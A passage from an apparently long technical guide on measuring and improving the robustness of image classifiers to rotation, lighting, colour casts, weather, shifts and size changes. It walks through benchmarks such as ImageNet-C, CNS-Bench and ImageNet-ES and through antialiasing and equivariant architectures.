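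Other recent tests measure whether models can identify the rotation itself. In *RotBench* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to identify a photograph's rotation from four possible angles. It was right for 99% of upright photographs but 5% of upside-down ones, below the 25% expected from guessing. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could recover the rotation between two views from a model's image encoder. The classifier detected that an object had turned more reliably than it estimated the angle.

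In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on embeddings to distinguish a rotated object from its mirror image. The middle layers of vision transformers usually worked better than the last layer, and networks trained to classify images did worse than CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. A low score may be a good sign for classification, because an embedding that doesn't change with pose lacks the information needed for the mirror-image task.

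*What DINO saw* (2026) comes closer to testing nuisance rotation. It used a simple classifier, trained on DINOv2's features for upright photographs, to label each part of an image. The score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 0.762 to 0.456 when the photographs were rotated by 90 degrees, even after the features were rotated back. A cyclic shift left the score almost unchanged, at 0.760. The features evidently change with orientation, but a classifier that combines evidence from the whole image might lose less accuracy.

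Of these newer tests, only ObjectNet measures how often a model correctly names the object in a single rotated image. A tester can also measure this by running Engstrom and colleagues' grid on the model, showing it each rotated copy without the original.

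## Testing changes of lighting, colour and weather

Changes in lighting are harder to simulate than changes in size or rotation, because an ordinary image file doesn't record where the lights were, how far away each surface was or what detail the sensor failed to capture.

### Why adjusting brightness differs from moving a lamp

Changing an image's brightness can permanently destroy information. If three pixels have values of 60, 140 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, halving them gives 30, 70 and 100, and doubling those restores the original. Doubling the original values should give 120, 280 and 400, but the file can't store anything above 255, so it holds 120, 255 and 255. The two brighter pixels are now identical, and no later processing can separate them. Photographers call this loss *clipping*. Strong dimming also destroys information, because the file stores whole numbers. Dividing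 the original values by 100 gives 0.6, 1.4 and 2, which round to 1, 1 and 2.

Now suppose the three pixels lie on the left, middle and right of a mug, with a lamp on the right. If the lamp moves to the left, the values might become 200, 140 and 60. No single multiplier produces this change, and the mug's shadow and the highlight on its glaze move too. Computing the new image requires knowing the shape and material of everything in the scene.

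Changing a camera's exposure has side effects. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the three settings that control it. Raising the ISO (the sensor's sensitivity) brightens the image but can add noise. A slower shutter lets in more light but blurs anything that moves, and a wider aperture lets in more light but leaves less of the scene in focus. Photographs with the same average brightness can therefore differ in noise, blur and focus.

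### Brightness, contrast and fog in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C alters existing image files, applying each corruption at five severities. Its brightness corruption adds a constant to each pixel's brightness and clips the result. This only makes images brighter, so a good score on it is not evidence that a classifier works in a dim room.

The contrast corruption moves every pixel towards the image's average colour. If it keeps a tenth of each pixel's difference from that average, the values 60, 140 and 200 become 126, 134 and 140. Stretching the values back out recovers the original almost exactly, so most of the information survives unless the corruption is extreme.

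The software simulates fog by blending a random cloud pattern into each image. It generates the pattern with the diamond-square algorithm, which fills a grid by averaging neighbouring points and adding smaller and smaller random amounts. The pattern is different for each image, but its thickness does not depend on distance, so a mountain can end up clearer than the hiker in front of it.

The corruption errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 correspond to these plain error rates, averaged over the five severities:

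| Network | Unchanged | Brightness | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 57% | 82% | 85% |
| VGG-19 | 28% | 38% | 61% | 68% |
| ResNet-18 | 30% | 39% | 64% | 67% |
| ResNet-50 | 24% | 32% | 54% | 61% |

ResNet-50 mislabelled more than half of the foggy and low-contrast images. The networks' ranking by accuracy depends on the corruption, since VGG-19 did better than ResNet-18 on foggy images but slightly worse on low-contrast ones.

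Later work suggests that the strength of a corruption matters as well. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) applied the contrast corruption at seven strengths and found that the ranking of the models changed with the strength. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that large vision models still have trouble with everyday edits of this kind.

### Colour casts from wrong white balance

Lamps and daylight differ in colour, so cameras apply *white balance*, a processing step that estimates the colour of the light and removes it, so that paper looks white both in daylight and under a yellow bulb. A wrong estimate gives the whole photograph a blue or orange cast. Afifi and Brown (2019) argue in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* that people often discard such photographs, which leaves few of them in training sets collected from the web.

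Multiplying the red, green and blue values by fixed factors doesn't reproduce a real cast, because cameras apply further nonlinear colour processing after white balance. Afifi and Brown instead used 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each with ten further versions made with five white-balance settings and two processing styles. For each version they fitted a matrix M of 3 by 9 numbers that maps the old colours to the new ones:

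new (R, G, B) ≈ M × (R, G, B, RG, RB, GB, R², G², B²)

To alter another photograph, the program finds the 25 photographs in the collection whose colours are most similar to its own and averages their matrices, giving closer matches more weight.

Six networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-101, lost between 10.2 and 11.2 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet photographs altered this way. These averages probably understate the effect of strong colour casts, because one of the five settings is usually close to the correct one and leaves the image nearly unchanged.

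The simulation may, however, exaggerate the loss of accuracy. Afifi and Brown also collected 518 raw files, which hold unprocessed sensor data, and rendered them with different white-balance settings, much as a camera would. An AlexNet retrained for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 scored 79.2% with automatic white balance and 73.4% with the varied settings, a loss of 5.8 points. The same network lost 13.6 points on CIFAR-10 test images with simulated colour casts. The two tests used different photographs, which may also explain part of the gap.

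Training AlexNet with realistic, simulated colour casts helped only slightly more than training it with ordinary random colour shifts. Its score on the varied raw renderings rose from 73.4% to 77.9% with random shifts and to 78.8% with simulated casts.

### Fog with depth and lamps in a scene

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, made corruptions that depend on the geometry of the scene. Their fog follows the standard optical model:

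foggy pixel = R × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

R is the clean pixel value, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance to the surface and β the density of the fog. If β is 0.1 per metre, 61% of the light from a surface 5 metres away reaches the camera, compared with 5% from a surface 30 metres away. In fog with a brightness of 220, a pixel value of 60 becomes 123 at 5 metres and 212 at 30 metres.

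Three lighting corruptions use the graphics program Blender to add lamps to a 3D mesh of the scene. The first puts a lamp at the camera, like a flash. The second puts one at a random place outside the view, which casts shadows, and the third adds several lamps of different strengths. A separate low-light corruption darkens the pixels and then adds the kind of noise a sensor produces in the dark.

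Photo collections such as ImageNet have no 3D meshes, but adding fog requires only the distance at each pixel, which another network can estimate from a single photograph. Kar and colleagues used such estimates to add fog to ImageNet images. They also compared their focus blur with blur from a commercial effects program and found that the two caused similar errors. This comparison doesn't show that the fog or the shadows are equally realistic.

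Most of the experiments with 3D corruptions tested networks that estimate depth or the direction surfaces face. For ImageNet classifiers, the 3D corruptions gave broadly similar results to ImageNet-C, with a few exceptions. A network trained on noise chosen to mislead it (ANT) did better than one trained on blends of altered images (AugMix) on ImageNet-C, but the two performed similarly on the 3D version. Some of ANT's advantage may therefore be specific to ImageNet-C's corruptions. These scores average over blur, noise and other changes, so they don't isolate the effect of lighting.

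A fully rendered scene would allow a cleaner test, because the tester could keep the object and camera still, move one lamp in small steps and record accuracy at each position. This would require a 3D model for every class, and Dünkel and colleagues add that weather such as snow is difficult to render with conventional graphics software.

### Photographs retaken under controlled light

Another approach is to use a real camera. For ImageNet-ES, Baek and colleagues displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on and off. They used five automatic exposures and either 27 or 64 manual combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, which produced 202,000 photographs.

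In the test set, the brightest combination of manual settings amplifies the scene about 160,000 times as much as the darkest, with ISO contributing a factor of 64, shutter speed a factor of 250 and aperture a factor of about 10. Some photographs lost the features needed to recognise the object, so an average over all the settings mixes the network's errors on recognisable images with errors on images that nobody could identify. Testers should report results for the automatic exposures separately.

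Baek and colleagues found that existing digital augmentations did not cover these camera changes. Adding the retaken photographs to the training data made networks more robust on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C. With good camera settings, EfficientNet, a compact convolutional network, performed about as well as much larger transformers. The settings that worked best for a network did not necessarily produce the photographs that looked best to people.

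A screen produces its own light, so a ceiling lamp has a limited effect on it. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, with six lighting conditions and 192,000 photographs of objects that don't emit light. The objects are printed pictures, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025). A lamp can brighten a print or cause glare, but because the print is flat, it can't move the shadow under a dog in the picture. The screen and print datasets therefore test exposure well, but they are poor tests of how classifiers handle a light moving around an object.

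The 2025 team also had the camera take several exposures and keep the one on which the classifier was most confident. In the best of their comparisons, this raised accuracy by 47.58%, which shows how much accuracy can depend on exposure alone.

### Weather from an image generator

CNS-Bench uses a *diffusion model*, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Asking such a model for "a fox in heavy snow" gives no control over the amount of snow and may also change the fox. Dünkel and colleagues solved this with *LoRA adapters*, small sets of adjustments to the generator's weights. They trained one adapter for each combination of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes, of which six are weather (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm) and eight are styles such as cartoon or painting. The generator then uses the weights

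θ + s × Δ

where θ are the original weights, Δ is the adapter and s is the strength. At s = 0 the image is unchanged, and the benchmark goes up to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. The adapter is active only for the last 75% of the noise-removal steps, because the early steps determine the layout of the picture.

The strength s has no physical unit. Raising it by 0.5 made the image match the description of the change better in 73% of cases, as measured by CLIP. People could clearly see the change in 24% of images at a strength of 1 and 84% at 2.5. High accuracy at low strengths is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

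When the change is strong, the object may disappear from the image. To remove such images, a filter makes four comparisons. CLIP compares the image with two text descriptions of the object, one of which includes the change, and CLIP and DINOv2 each compare it with the unchanged version. The filter discards the image if at least two comparisons fall below their thresholds. On images that people had labelled, it removed 88% of those that had lost their object and 12% of the good ones. A filter based only on CLIP's text comparison removed 90% of those that had lost their object, but also 36% of the good ones. The good images it removed tended to be hard to classify, which made ResNet-50 look more robust than it was. In a final check of 300 images from the filtered benchmark, people found three without the right object.

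The filter may still favour some models. Dünkel and colleagues kept ImageNet-trained networks out of it to avoid bias, but they also tested CLIP and DINOv2 models on the benchmark. Images that CLIP and DINOv2 no longer match to the object are the most likely to be missing.

The table shows accuracy averaged over all 14 changes. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and DeiT3 is a vision transformer with an updated training recipe:

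| Model | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 92% | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

CLIP has the lowest accuracy of the five on unchanged images but the second highest at full strength, and ConvNeXt's two-point lead over DeiT3 disappears. Errors accumulated gradually as snow increased, whereas the networks abruptly began to misclassify many cartoon images at a strength of 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the networks may have given these images the ImageNet label "comic book". That label is arguably reasonable for a cartoon, so the average over all 14 changes may be a poor measure of robustness to weather.

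The choice of score affects which model ranks as most robust here as well. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that VMamba, a newer type of network called a state-space model, is more robust than convolutional networks and transformers. VMamba has the lowest relative corruption error, at 0.57, compared with 0.61 for DeiT3-B and 0.69 for ConvNeXt-B. But ConvNeXt-B has a slightly lower total corruption error, at 0.36, compared with 0.37 for VMamba and 0.40 for DeiT3-B.

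### Comparing the tests

Versions of ResNet-50 lost about 8 points under ImageNet-C's brightness changes, 30 in its fog, 37 at low contrast, 11 under simulated colour casts and 18 at CNS-Bench's highest strength. These losses don't show which change is most dangerous, because the designers of each test chose how strong to make the changes, the networks were trained differently, and CNS-Bench covers only 100 classes. A tester who wants to rank the risks for a particular camera has to measure how much the light and weather vary where it will be used.

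Real photographs provide a partial check on the generated weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the ten object categories of OOD-CV, a collection that includes 500 test photographs taken in bad weather. The model labelled 68.4% of these correctly. On generated snow, rain and fog, its accuracy stayed around 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and then fell, but remained above the score for real photographs. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the difference to other flaws in the real photographs, such as noise, low image quality and partly hidden objects. The generated weather may also be too mild, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

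Fog reduced accuracy more than rain or snow in both sets. In the real photographs, accuracy was 62.5% in fog, 66.2% in rain and 70.3% in snow. But only 24 of the photographs show fog, so the fog figure has a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

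## Finding the cause: subsampling and biased training photographs

When a one-pixel shift changes a classifier's label, the tester has to find the cause, because a fault in the architecture and a gap in the training data need different fixes. Azulay and Weiss found evidence of both. Subsampling in the network allows a shift to affect the output. Shifts affect some images much more than others because most training photographs show the object centred and at a standard size, and networks learn to ignore shifts mainly in pictures of that kind.

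### Why a network without strides ignores shifts

Take one feature map and write r(x) for its value at position x. If no layer subsamples, shifting the image by δ pixels shifts the whole map by δ, so the new value at x is r(x − δ). Global pooling adds up the values at all positions (and divides by their number, which stays the same):

sum over x of r(x − δ) = sum over x of r(x)

Both sides contain the same numbers in a different order, so the pooled value can't change. This is true of every feature map, so the class scores can't change either. The argument doesn't depend on the weights, so it covers untrained networks and patterns that never occurred in training. But it assumes that everything the filters respond to stays inside the frame.

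Shift invariance also requires global pooling, which VGG16 lacks. Its final layers give each position in the last feature map its own weights, so its output could depend on position even without strides. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) replaced those layers with global average pooling and tested the network on 160 ImageNet classes. The average relative loss of performance under shifts fell from 0.09 to 0.05. The remaining sensitivity was periodic, with accuracy peaking where the shift matched the stride of the pooling layers.

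### What subsampling breaks

Suppose a filter responds only when an eye is exactly beneath its centre, so its feature map contains a single 1 and is otherwise zero. With a stride of 2, the network keeps every second position. The pooled sum is 1 if the eye falls on a kept position and 0 otherwise, so a one-pixel shift changes the sum from one value to the other.

Smoother feature maps don't have this problem. Azulay and Weiss call a map *shiftable* if interpolation from the values the network keeps recovers the value at every position:

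r(x) = sum over i of B(x − xᵢ) × r(xᵢ)

Here the xᵢ are the positions that the network keeps, and B is a fixed pattern of interpolation weights. Adding up both sides over all positions x, and changing the order of the two sums, gives

sum over x of r(x) = sum over i of [r(xᵢ) × sum over x of B(x − xᵢ)] = K × sum over i of r(xᵢ)

K is the total of the interpolation weights, and it is the same for every i because centring B on a different position doesn't change its total. The sum of the kept values is therefore the full sum divided by K. Shifting the map doesn't change the full sum, and the shifted map is still shiftable because it contains the same detail, so the sum of the kept values doesn't change either. The individual kept values may all change.

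By the Shannon–Nyquist sampling theorem, this requires a sampling frequency at least twice the highest frequency in the map. A stride of s keeps one value every s pixels, so the finest ripple in the map must be at least 2s pixels long, or four pixels for a stride of 2. Subsampling turns finer ripples into false, coarser ones, an effect called aliasing. The strides of ResNet50 multiply to 32, so its last feature map is shiftable only if it contains no ripple shorter than 64 pixels, measured on the input image. Sixty-four pixels is more than a quarter of the width of a 224-pixel image.

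When the condition fails, the output is guaranteed to stay the same only for shifts by a multiple of the total subsampling factor. In InceptionResNetV2 this factor is 60 in each direction, so the guarantee covers only one in 3,600 shifts. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* reports that the feature maps in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 moved exactly with the image until the first subsampling step. After that, they did so only for shifts by multiples of two pixels, and each further subsampling step doubled that number.

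### Why smoothing is only a partial remedy

The usual remedy in signal processing is *antialiasing*, which means smoothing a signal before subsampling it. A small example by Azulay and Weiss shows why this isn't enough in a neural network. It starts with two signals of seven values, each with a single spike, one position apart. The blur spreads each spike with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. The network then keeps every second value, starting with the first, and a threshold sets everything below 5 to zero:

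| Step | First signal | Its sum | Second signal | Its sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Blurred | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| Sampled | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| Thresholded at 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 |

Sampling the original spikes without the blur would have given sums of 0 and 1, so the blur removes the difference. According to a formula from Chaman and Dokmanić, the sum of the values kept at a stride of 2 is half the plain sum plus or minus half the alternating sum, in which the values are added and subtracted in turn. The sign depends on which positions the network keeps. For the blurred spike, the plain sum is 16 and the alternating sum is 1 − 4 + 6 − 4 + 1 = 0, so the kept values sum to 8 either way.

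The threshold undoes this because it acts on each value separately, and the two signals have the same sum but different values. A standard ReLU with a bias of −5 would subtract 5 from each value and then set negative results to zero, giving sums of 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 6. In both cases, the next layer detects the feature in one position and misses it in the other.

Even an ideal blur, which removes exactly the frequencies above the limit, wouldn't solve the problem. The first sampled signal would be a single 1, and the second would have two central values of about 0.64, surrounded by small ripples. Both sum to 1, but any threshold between 0.64 and 1 keeps the first and erases the second. Whether a real network fails in this way therefore depends on the weights and thresholds it learned.

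To see where real networks lose their stability, Azulay and Weiss trained a separate classifier on the output of each of several layers. For classifiers trained on early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time, and this rate rose with depth. This fits the theory, in which each further stride and nonlinearity adds aliasing. However, classifiers trained on early layers are also much cruder, and they can be stable just because they respond to little in the image.

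### How photographers' habits limit what the network learns

Azulay and Weiss point out that a network trained on random crops can eliminate its training errors by becoming insensitive to shifts only in the training images and similar pictures. It could in principle learn filters that respond only to coarse patterns, which would make its feature maps shiftable, but it doesn't need them to fit the training data.

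Only a narrow range of images counts as similar to the training photographs, because photographers tend to centre an object and fill a standard share of the frame with it. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes by hand in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that the eyes' positions and spacing varied little, because almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. Touvron and colleagues note that photographers' habit of centring objects is also why the standard test procedure keeps only the middle of each photograph.

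If the learned invariance covers only typical photographs, it should weaken when objects appear at unusual sizes. It did weaken in the black-frame test, where about 10% of predictions changed near the expected size and 30% changed around 100 pixels, though the wider borders may have contributed to the increase.

In a second experiment, Azulay and Weiss avoided artificial borders by using only crops, as in training. They scored how typical each of 1,000 test images was. To do this, they took the image's features from the layer just before ResNet50's final classification, found the ten training images with the most similar features, and averaged the correlations. The chance that a one-pixel shift changed the label was close to zero for the most typical images and approached 0.3 for the least typical, such as a photograph of a distant dog among several other objects. Three different networks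 gave similar results, which suggests that the cause lies in the training set they share.

Atypical images are also harder to classify, so their top two classes may be nearly tied, in which case a tiny change in the scores can change the label. Azulay and Weiss checked a related possibility by sorting the images by the network's confidence instead of by typicality. Confidence also predicted sensitivity, but apparently less well than typicality did. Near-ties are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though they may explain part of it.

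Chaman and Dokmanić made images atypical in a more controlled way, by turning CIFAR-10's test images upside down. This leaves the amount of fine detail unchanged, so any extra instability must come from unfamiliar content. They measured consistency under cyclic shifts of up to three pixels. Consistency fell from 97.84% to 84.94% for a ResNet-18 trained on shifted images, and from 98.19% to 89.21% for one with antialiasing. Accuracy roughly halved, so near-ties may again account for some of the drop in consistency.

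Learned invariance to rotation also weakens on unfamiliar images. In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020), networks trained on images of digits or clothes rotated by multiples of 90 degrees gave stable outputs for new images of the same kind. On images of a different kind, the outputs varied more with rotation, and by amounts that differed more between training runs. Kvinge and colleagues found that ordinary networks trained with rotations kept some of their invariance on unfamiliar data, where they were only slightly less invariant than networks with built-in equivariance and far more invariant than untrained ones.

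Some evidence suggests that invariance to shifts extends to a wider range of images than Azulay and Weiss concluded. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trained networks on small objects at the left edge of a black canvas and tested them with the same objects elsewhere on the canvas. Most networks without earlier training failed when the objects were moved a short distance. Training on ImageNet beforehand raised accuracy at the new positions for every network and dataset, even though the digits, characters and rendered objects looked nothing like ImageNet photographs.

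The two results are compatible because a network can recognise an object at 90% of positions and still change its label between many neighbouring ones. Biscione and Bowers also found that later training can undo the learned invariance. One set of networks had learned to classify rendered objects anywhere on the canvas with at least 95% accuracy. After further training on the same objects at a single position, their accuracy over the whole canvas fell to 79.56%. A developer who adapts a pretrained network to a fixed camera should therefore repeat the shift test afterwards.

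### How three remedies performed

Azulay and Weiss tested one remedy aimed at aliasing, one aimed at the training data, and one that removes subsampling altogether.

For the first, they used ImageNet networks with the antialiasing filters from *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*. In the embedding test, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time when the embedded picture had an unfamiliar size. The ordinary PyTorch networks had changed their labels 18 to 20% of the time in the black-frame test. With crops, the antialiased networks were stable on typical images but changed their labels up to 20% of the time on atypical ones.

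Azulay and Weiss blame the nonlinearities, as in the seven-value example. Another possible cause is that the antialiased versions of ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet left the first strided convolution unfiltered to save computation, so some ordinary aliasing remained. The experiment can't separate the two causes, so it shows that this particular set of filters is insufficient but is weaker evidence against antialiasing in general. In tests by Shifman and Weiss, AFC, which is designed to be free of aliasing, changed its label for about 1% of random one-pixel realistic shifts, compared with 5.5% for ResNet50.

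The second remedy was more data augmentation. Azulay and Weiss trained ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 in three ways: without augmentation, with pictures shrunk and placed at random on a black background, and with pictures enlarged and cropped. Each kind of augmentation made the network more stable mainly within the range of sizes used in training. They found no sign that the networks had learned to ignore shifts in general.

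Finally, they trained two small AlexNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, one with strides and one without. Both reached about 80% accuracy. The network without strides was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for pictures shrunk or enlarged to sizes not seen in training. This is the best evidence that subsampling allows shifts to affect the output, because removing it eliminated the effect without changing the training data.

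Removing the strides is practical in small networks for small images, but rarely for large images. For a 224-pixel image, the last feature map of ResNet50 has 7 × 7 = 49 positions. Without strides it would have 50,176, or 1,024 times as many.

### Diagnosing a failing model

The tester first checks whether the network has global pooling. If it doesn't, its final layers may depend on position, and the remedy is to replace them. If it does, the tester multiplies all the strides to get the total subsampling factor, which is 32 for ResNet50.

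Next, the tester places an object on a plain background with a wide margin, moves it one pixel at a time over at least twice that factor, and plots the probability of the top class. If the curve returns to nearly the same value at 32 and 64 pixels but varies in between, subsampling is the cause. If it drifts without repeating, the more likely cause is the edges of the frame or some other dependence on position. In a vision transformer, cutting the image into patches acts as a stride of one patch width, and Gruver and colleagues found that this step contributes more to the equivariance error than any other. Many transformers also add information about each patch's position, so their curve may not repeat exactly.

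The plot should include half-pixel shifts, made with careful interpolation, because a network can pass the whole-pixel test and still fail with fractional shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports that a transformer with a subsampling method designed for whole-pixel cyclic shifts was 100.0% consistent for those shifts but only 94.0% for half-pixel shifts.

Another possible cause is the new content that enters at the edge of the frame in realistic shifts. Chaman and Dokmanić point out that each layer amplifies the resulting differences and spreads them further across the image. Their ResNet-18 with shift-invariant subsampling was 100% consistent under cyclic shifts but 95.12% consistent under shifts made by cropping, compared with 90.81% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Correcting the subsampling therefore left about half of the label changes that cropping caused on these tiny images.

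The tester can separate edge effects from subsampling in a trained network by computing the values that the strides normally skip. Azulay and Weiss prove that if subsampling by a factor of s is removed and the weights of the later filters are spaced s pixels apart, every s-th result matches the original network's values. The tester can therefore set all strides to 1, space out the later filters' weights to match and pool over every position, without retraining. This is slow, but a few hundred images are enough. Subsampling caused the label changes that disappear, and edge effects caused the rest.

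The last step is to find which images fail. The tester sorts the test images by typicality, using the ten nearest training images, and plots how often the label changes under realistic shifts. If the training set isn't available, as with many large pretrained models, the tester can use the network's confidence as a weaker substitute for typicality. Comparing images with similar gaps between their top two classes helps exclude near-ties. The upside-down test is quicker and needs no training images, but it works only if upside-down pictures were rare in training.

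If the classifier fails mostly on atypical images, the remedy depends on what it will receive in use. For a camera that always records small, distant objects, adding such pictures to the training set should help, because they will then fall within the trained range. If nobody can predict the images, adding more data of a known kind offers less protection, and changing how the network subsamples is safer. Failures that are equally common among typical images also suggest a problem with the architecture.

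### What carries over to changes of size

The argument about aliasing still applies approximately to very small changes of size. Enlarging a centred picture from 100 to 101 pixels moves its edges outward by half a pixel, while a part ten pixels wide grows by only a tenth of a pixel. Each part therefore mostly shifts, but by different amounts and in different directions. Azulay and Weiss prove that pooling over a shiftable map is invariant when separate regions of the image shift by different amounts, as long as each feature and the area it depends on stay within one region.

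Measurements by Gruver and colleagues support this. They found that each ResNet-50 layer's share of the equivariance error was almost the same whether the image was shifted, rotated or resized. Their measure covers only tiny transformations, so searching for aliasing layer by layer helps explain why enlarging an image by one pixel changes its label, but not why a classifier fails on objects half their usual size.

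Large changes in size cause problems even without subsampling. A filter that fits a small plus sign responds weakly to one twice as large, whatever the stride. Pooling also causes problems. Doubling the width of a textured object quadruples the area where a texture filter responds, so the pooled average can rise as much as fourfold. The network without strides was invariant to shifts at every size, but it was not guaranteed to give the same label at different sizes.

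The plot of output against shift therefore has no equivalent for size, because no size factor has to return the output to its starting value. Touvron and colleagues also note that convolutional networks respond predictably to shifts but not to changes of size, so they have to learn invariance to size from data. The typicality test can still be used for size. The tester sorts the failures by the object's width at the network's input and compares those widths with the widths in the training images, measured after the random crops.

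## Building invariance into the architecture

The best argument for building invariance into a network is that the guarantee covers every input. A network without strides can be proved invariant to shifts whatever its weights or training photographs, so the guarantee holds for a distant dog among furniture as well as for a centred close-up. Learned invariance tends to be weakest on unusual pictures, which developers are also least likely to have tested.

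A built-in mechanism also reduces the amount of training data a network needs. Perzanowski and Lindeberg argue that ordinary networks mostly interpolate between their training examples, so they shouldn't be expected to work on sizes far outside the training range. If the architecture handles changes in size, training photographs taken from one distance should be enough. Data augmentation can widen the range, but Altstidl and colleagues point out that the network then has to learn additional filters for the same pattern at other sizes.

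These guarantees ensure only that the output stays the same, not that it is correct, and they hold only for the exact set of transformations covered by the proof. A reader therefore needs to know that set to judge a claim of "provable invariance".

### Shifts

*Max-pooling*, a common way to subsample, keeps the largest value in each small window. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* uses the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 as an example. Max-pooling with windows two values wide and a stride of 2 turns this row into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row first shifts by one position, with the value at the end wrapping around to the other side, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1.

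Zhang's remedy begins by splitting max-pooling into two steps. Moving the window one position at a time gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, which simply moves with the row. The damage comes from then dropping every second value, so Zhang inserts a blur before that step. With blur weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, for example, the results are:

| Method | Original row | Row moved by one position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary max-pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
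| Maximum, blur, then subsampling | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

Both blurred results add up to 3, whereas the ordinary ones add up to 2 and 4. But the individual values still differ, so a later nonlinearity can make the totals differ again, as in the seven-value example by Azulay and Weiss. Blurring makes label changes less common but doesn't rule them out.

Strided convolutions can be modified in the same way. The network computes the convolution at every position, applies the ReLU, blurs the result and only then subsamples. With a stride of 2, the modified layer needs four times as many multiplications as the original.

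*Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) notes that a feature map full of fine detail needs a strong blur, but that too strong a blur removes part of the signal. Its method learns the blur widths during training and requires deeper layers to blur more.

Chaman and Dokmanić obtain a guarantee without blur by choosing which values to keep based on the feature map itself. With a stride of 2, a row can be sampled at either its odd or its even positions. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), keeps the set with the larger total magnitude, measured for example by the sum of squares. In the row 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the odd positions hold 0, 1, 0, 1, with a sum of squares of 2, and the even positions hold 1, 1, 1, 1, with a sum of 4, so APS keeps the even positions. When the row moves by one, those four ones land on the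 odd positions, and APS keeps the odd positions instead.

Later layers therefore receive the same values, at most shifted, and nonlinearities don't change that. The same principle applies in two dimensions, with four grids to choose from. After global pooling, the output is identical for every cyclic shift by whole pixels, whatever the weights.

Both conditions, "cyclic" and "whole pixels", matter. Chaman and Dokmanić used circular padding, in which filters at one edge of the frame read pixels from the opposite edge, and measured consistency with cyclic shifts. If two grids have nearly equal totals, the new column that a realistic shift brings into the frame can change which grid is selected. A half-pixel shift creates values that weren't on any of the grids. Chaman and Dokmanić still recommend a slight blur before APS selects a grid, because it can improve accuracy.

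Alias-free networks aim to cover fractional shifts as well, which requires nonlinearities that don't cause aliasing. A little trigonometry shows how this is possible. Squaring a ripple gives a constant plus a ripple half as long:

cos²(ωx) = ½ + ½ cos(2ωx)

Squaring the values of a ripple three pixels long produces a ripple 1.5 pixels long. The pixel grid can't represent ripples shorter than two pixels, so a false ripple of three pixels appears instead. The network can prevent this by interpolating the feature map onto a grid twice as fine before squaring, so that the new ripple is three grid steps long. It then smooths away any ripples too short for the original grid and returns to that grid.

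This works for squaring because the result contains only a limited amount of new detail. A ReLU's sharp corner creates arbitrarily fine detail, so no finite grid is fine enough. AFC, the alias-free network that Michaeli and colleagues published in 2023, therefore uses polynomials as its nonlinearities. Each polynomial has to process four times as many values on the finer grid. The proof still assumes cyclic shifts, which is why AFC changed some labels when Shifman and Weiss tested it with realistic shifts.

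### Rotation by quarter turns

The usual way to build rotation handling into the architecture is *group convolution*, which applies each filter in several orientations. For example, if a filter detects edges with the bright side on the right, the network uses four copies of it, rotated clockwise by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. These detect edges with the bright side on the right, bottom, left and top, respectively, and each copy produces its own feature map.

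If the image rotates 90 degrees clockwise, an edge that was bright on the right becomes bright at the bottom. Its response moves from the "right" map to the "bottom" map, at the rotated position. The four maps therefore contain the same values as before, but each map has rotated and taken the place of the next. This is equivariance, where T′ both rotates the maps and reorders them.

The next layer has to follow this order. A corner detector in the second layer might respond to a "right" edge next to a "bottom" edge, so it has a separate grid of weights for each of the four maps. To turn the detector by 90 degrees, the network turns all four grids and moves each one to the next map. After the last layer, the network takes the average or maximum over the four orientations and all positions, which makes the result invariant to quarter turns.

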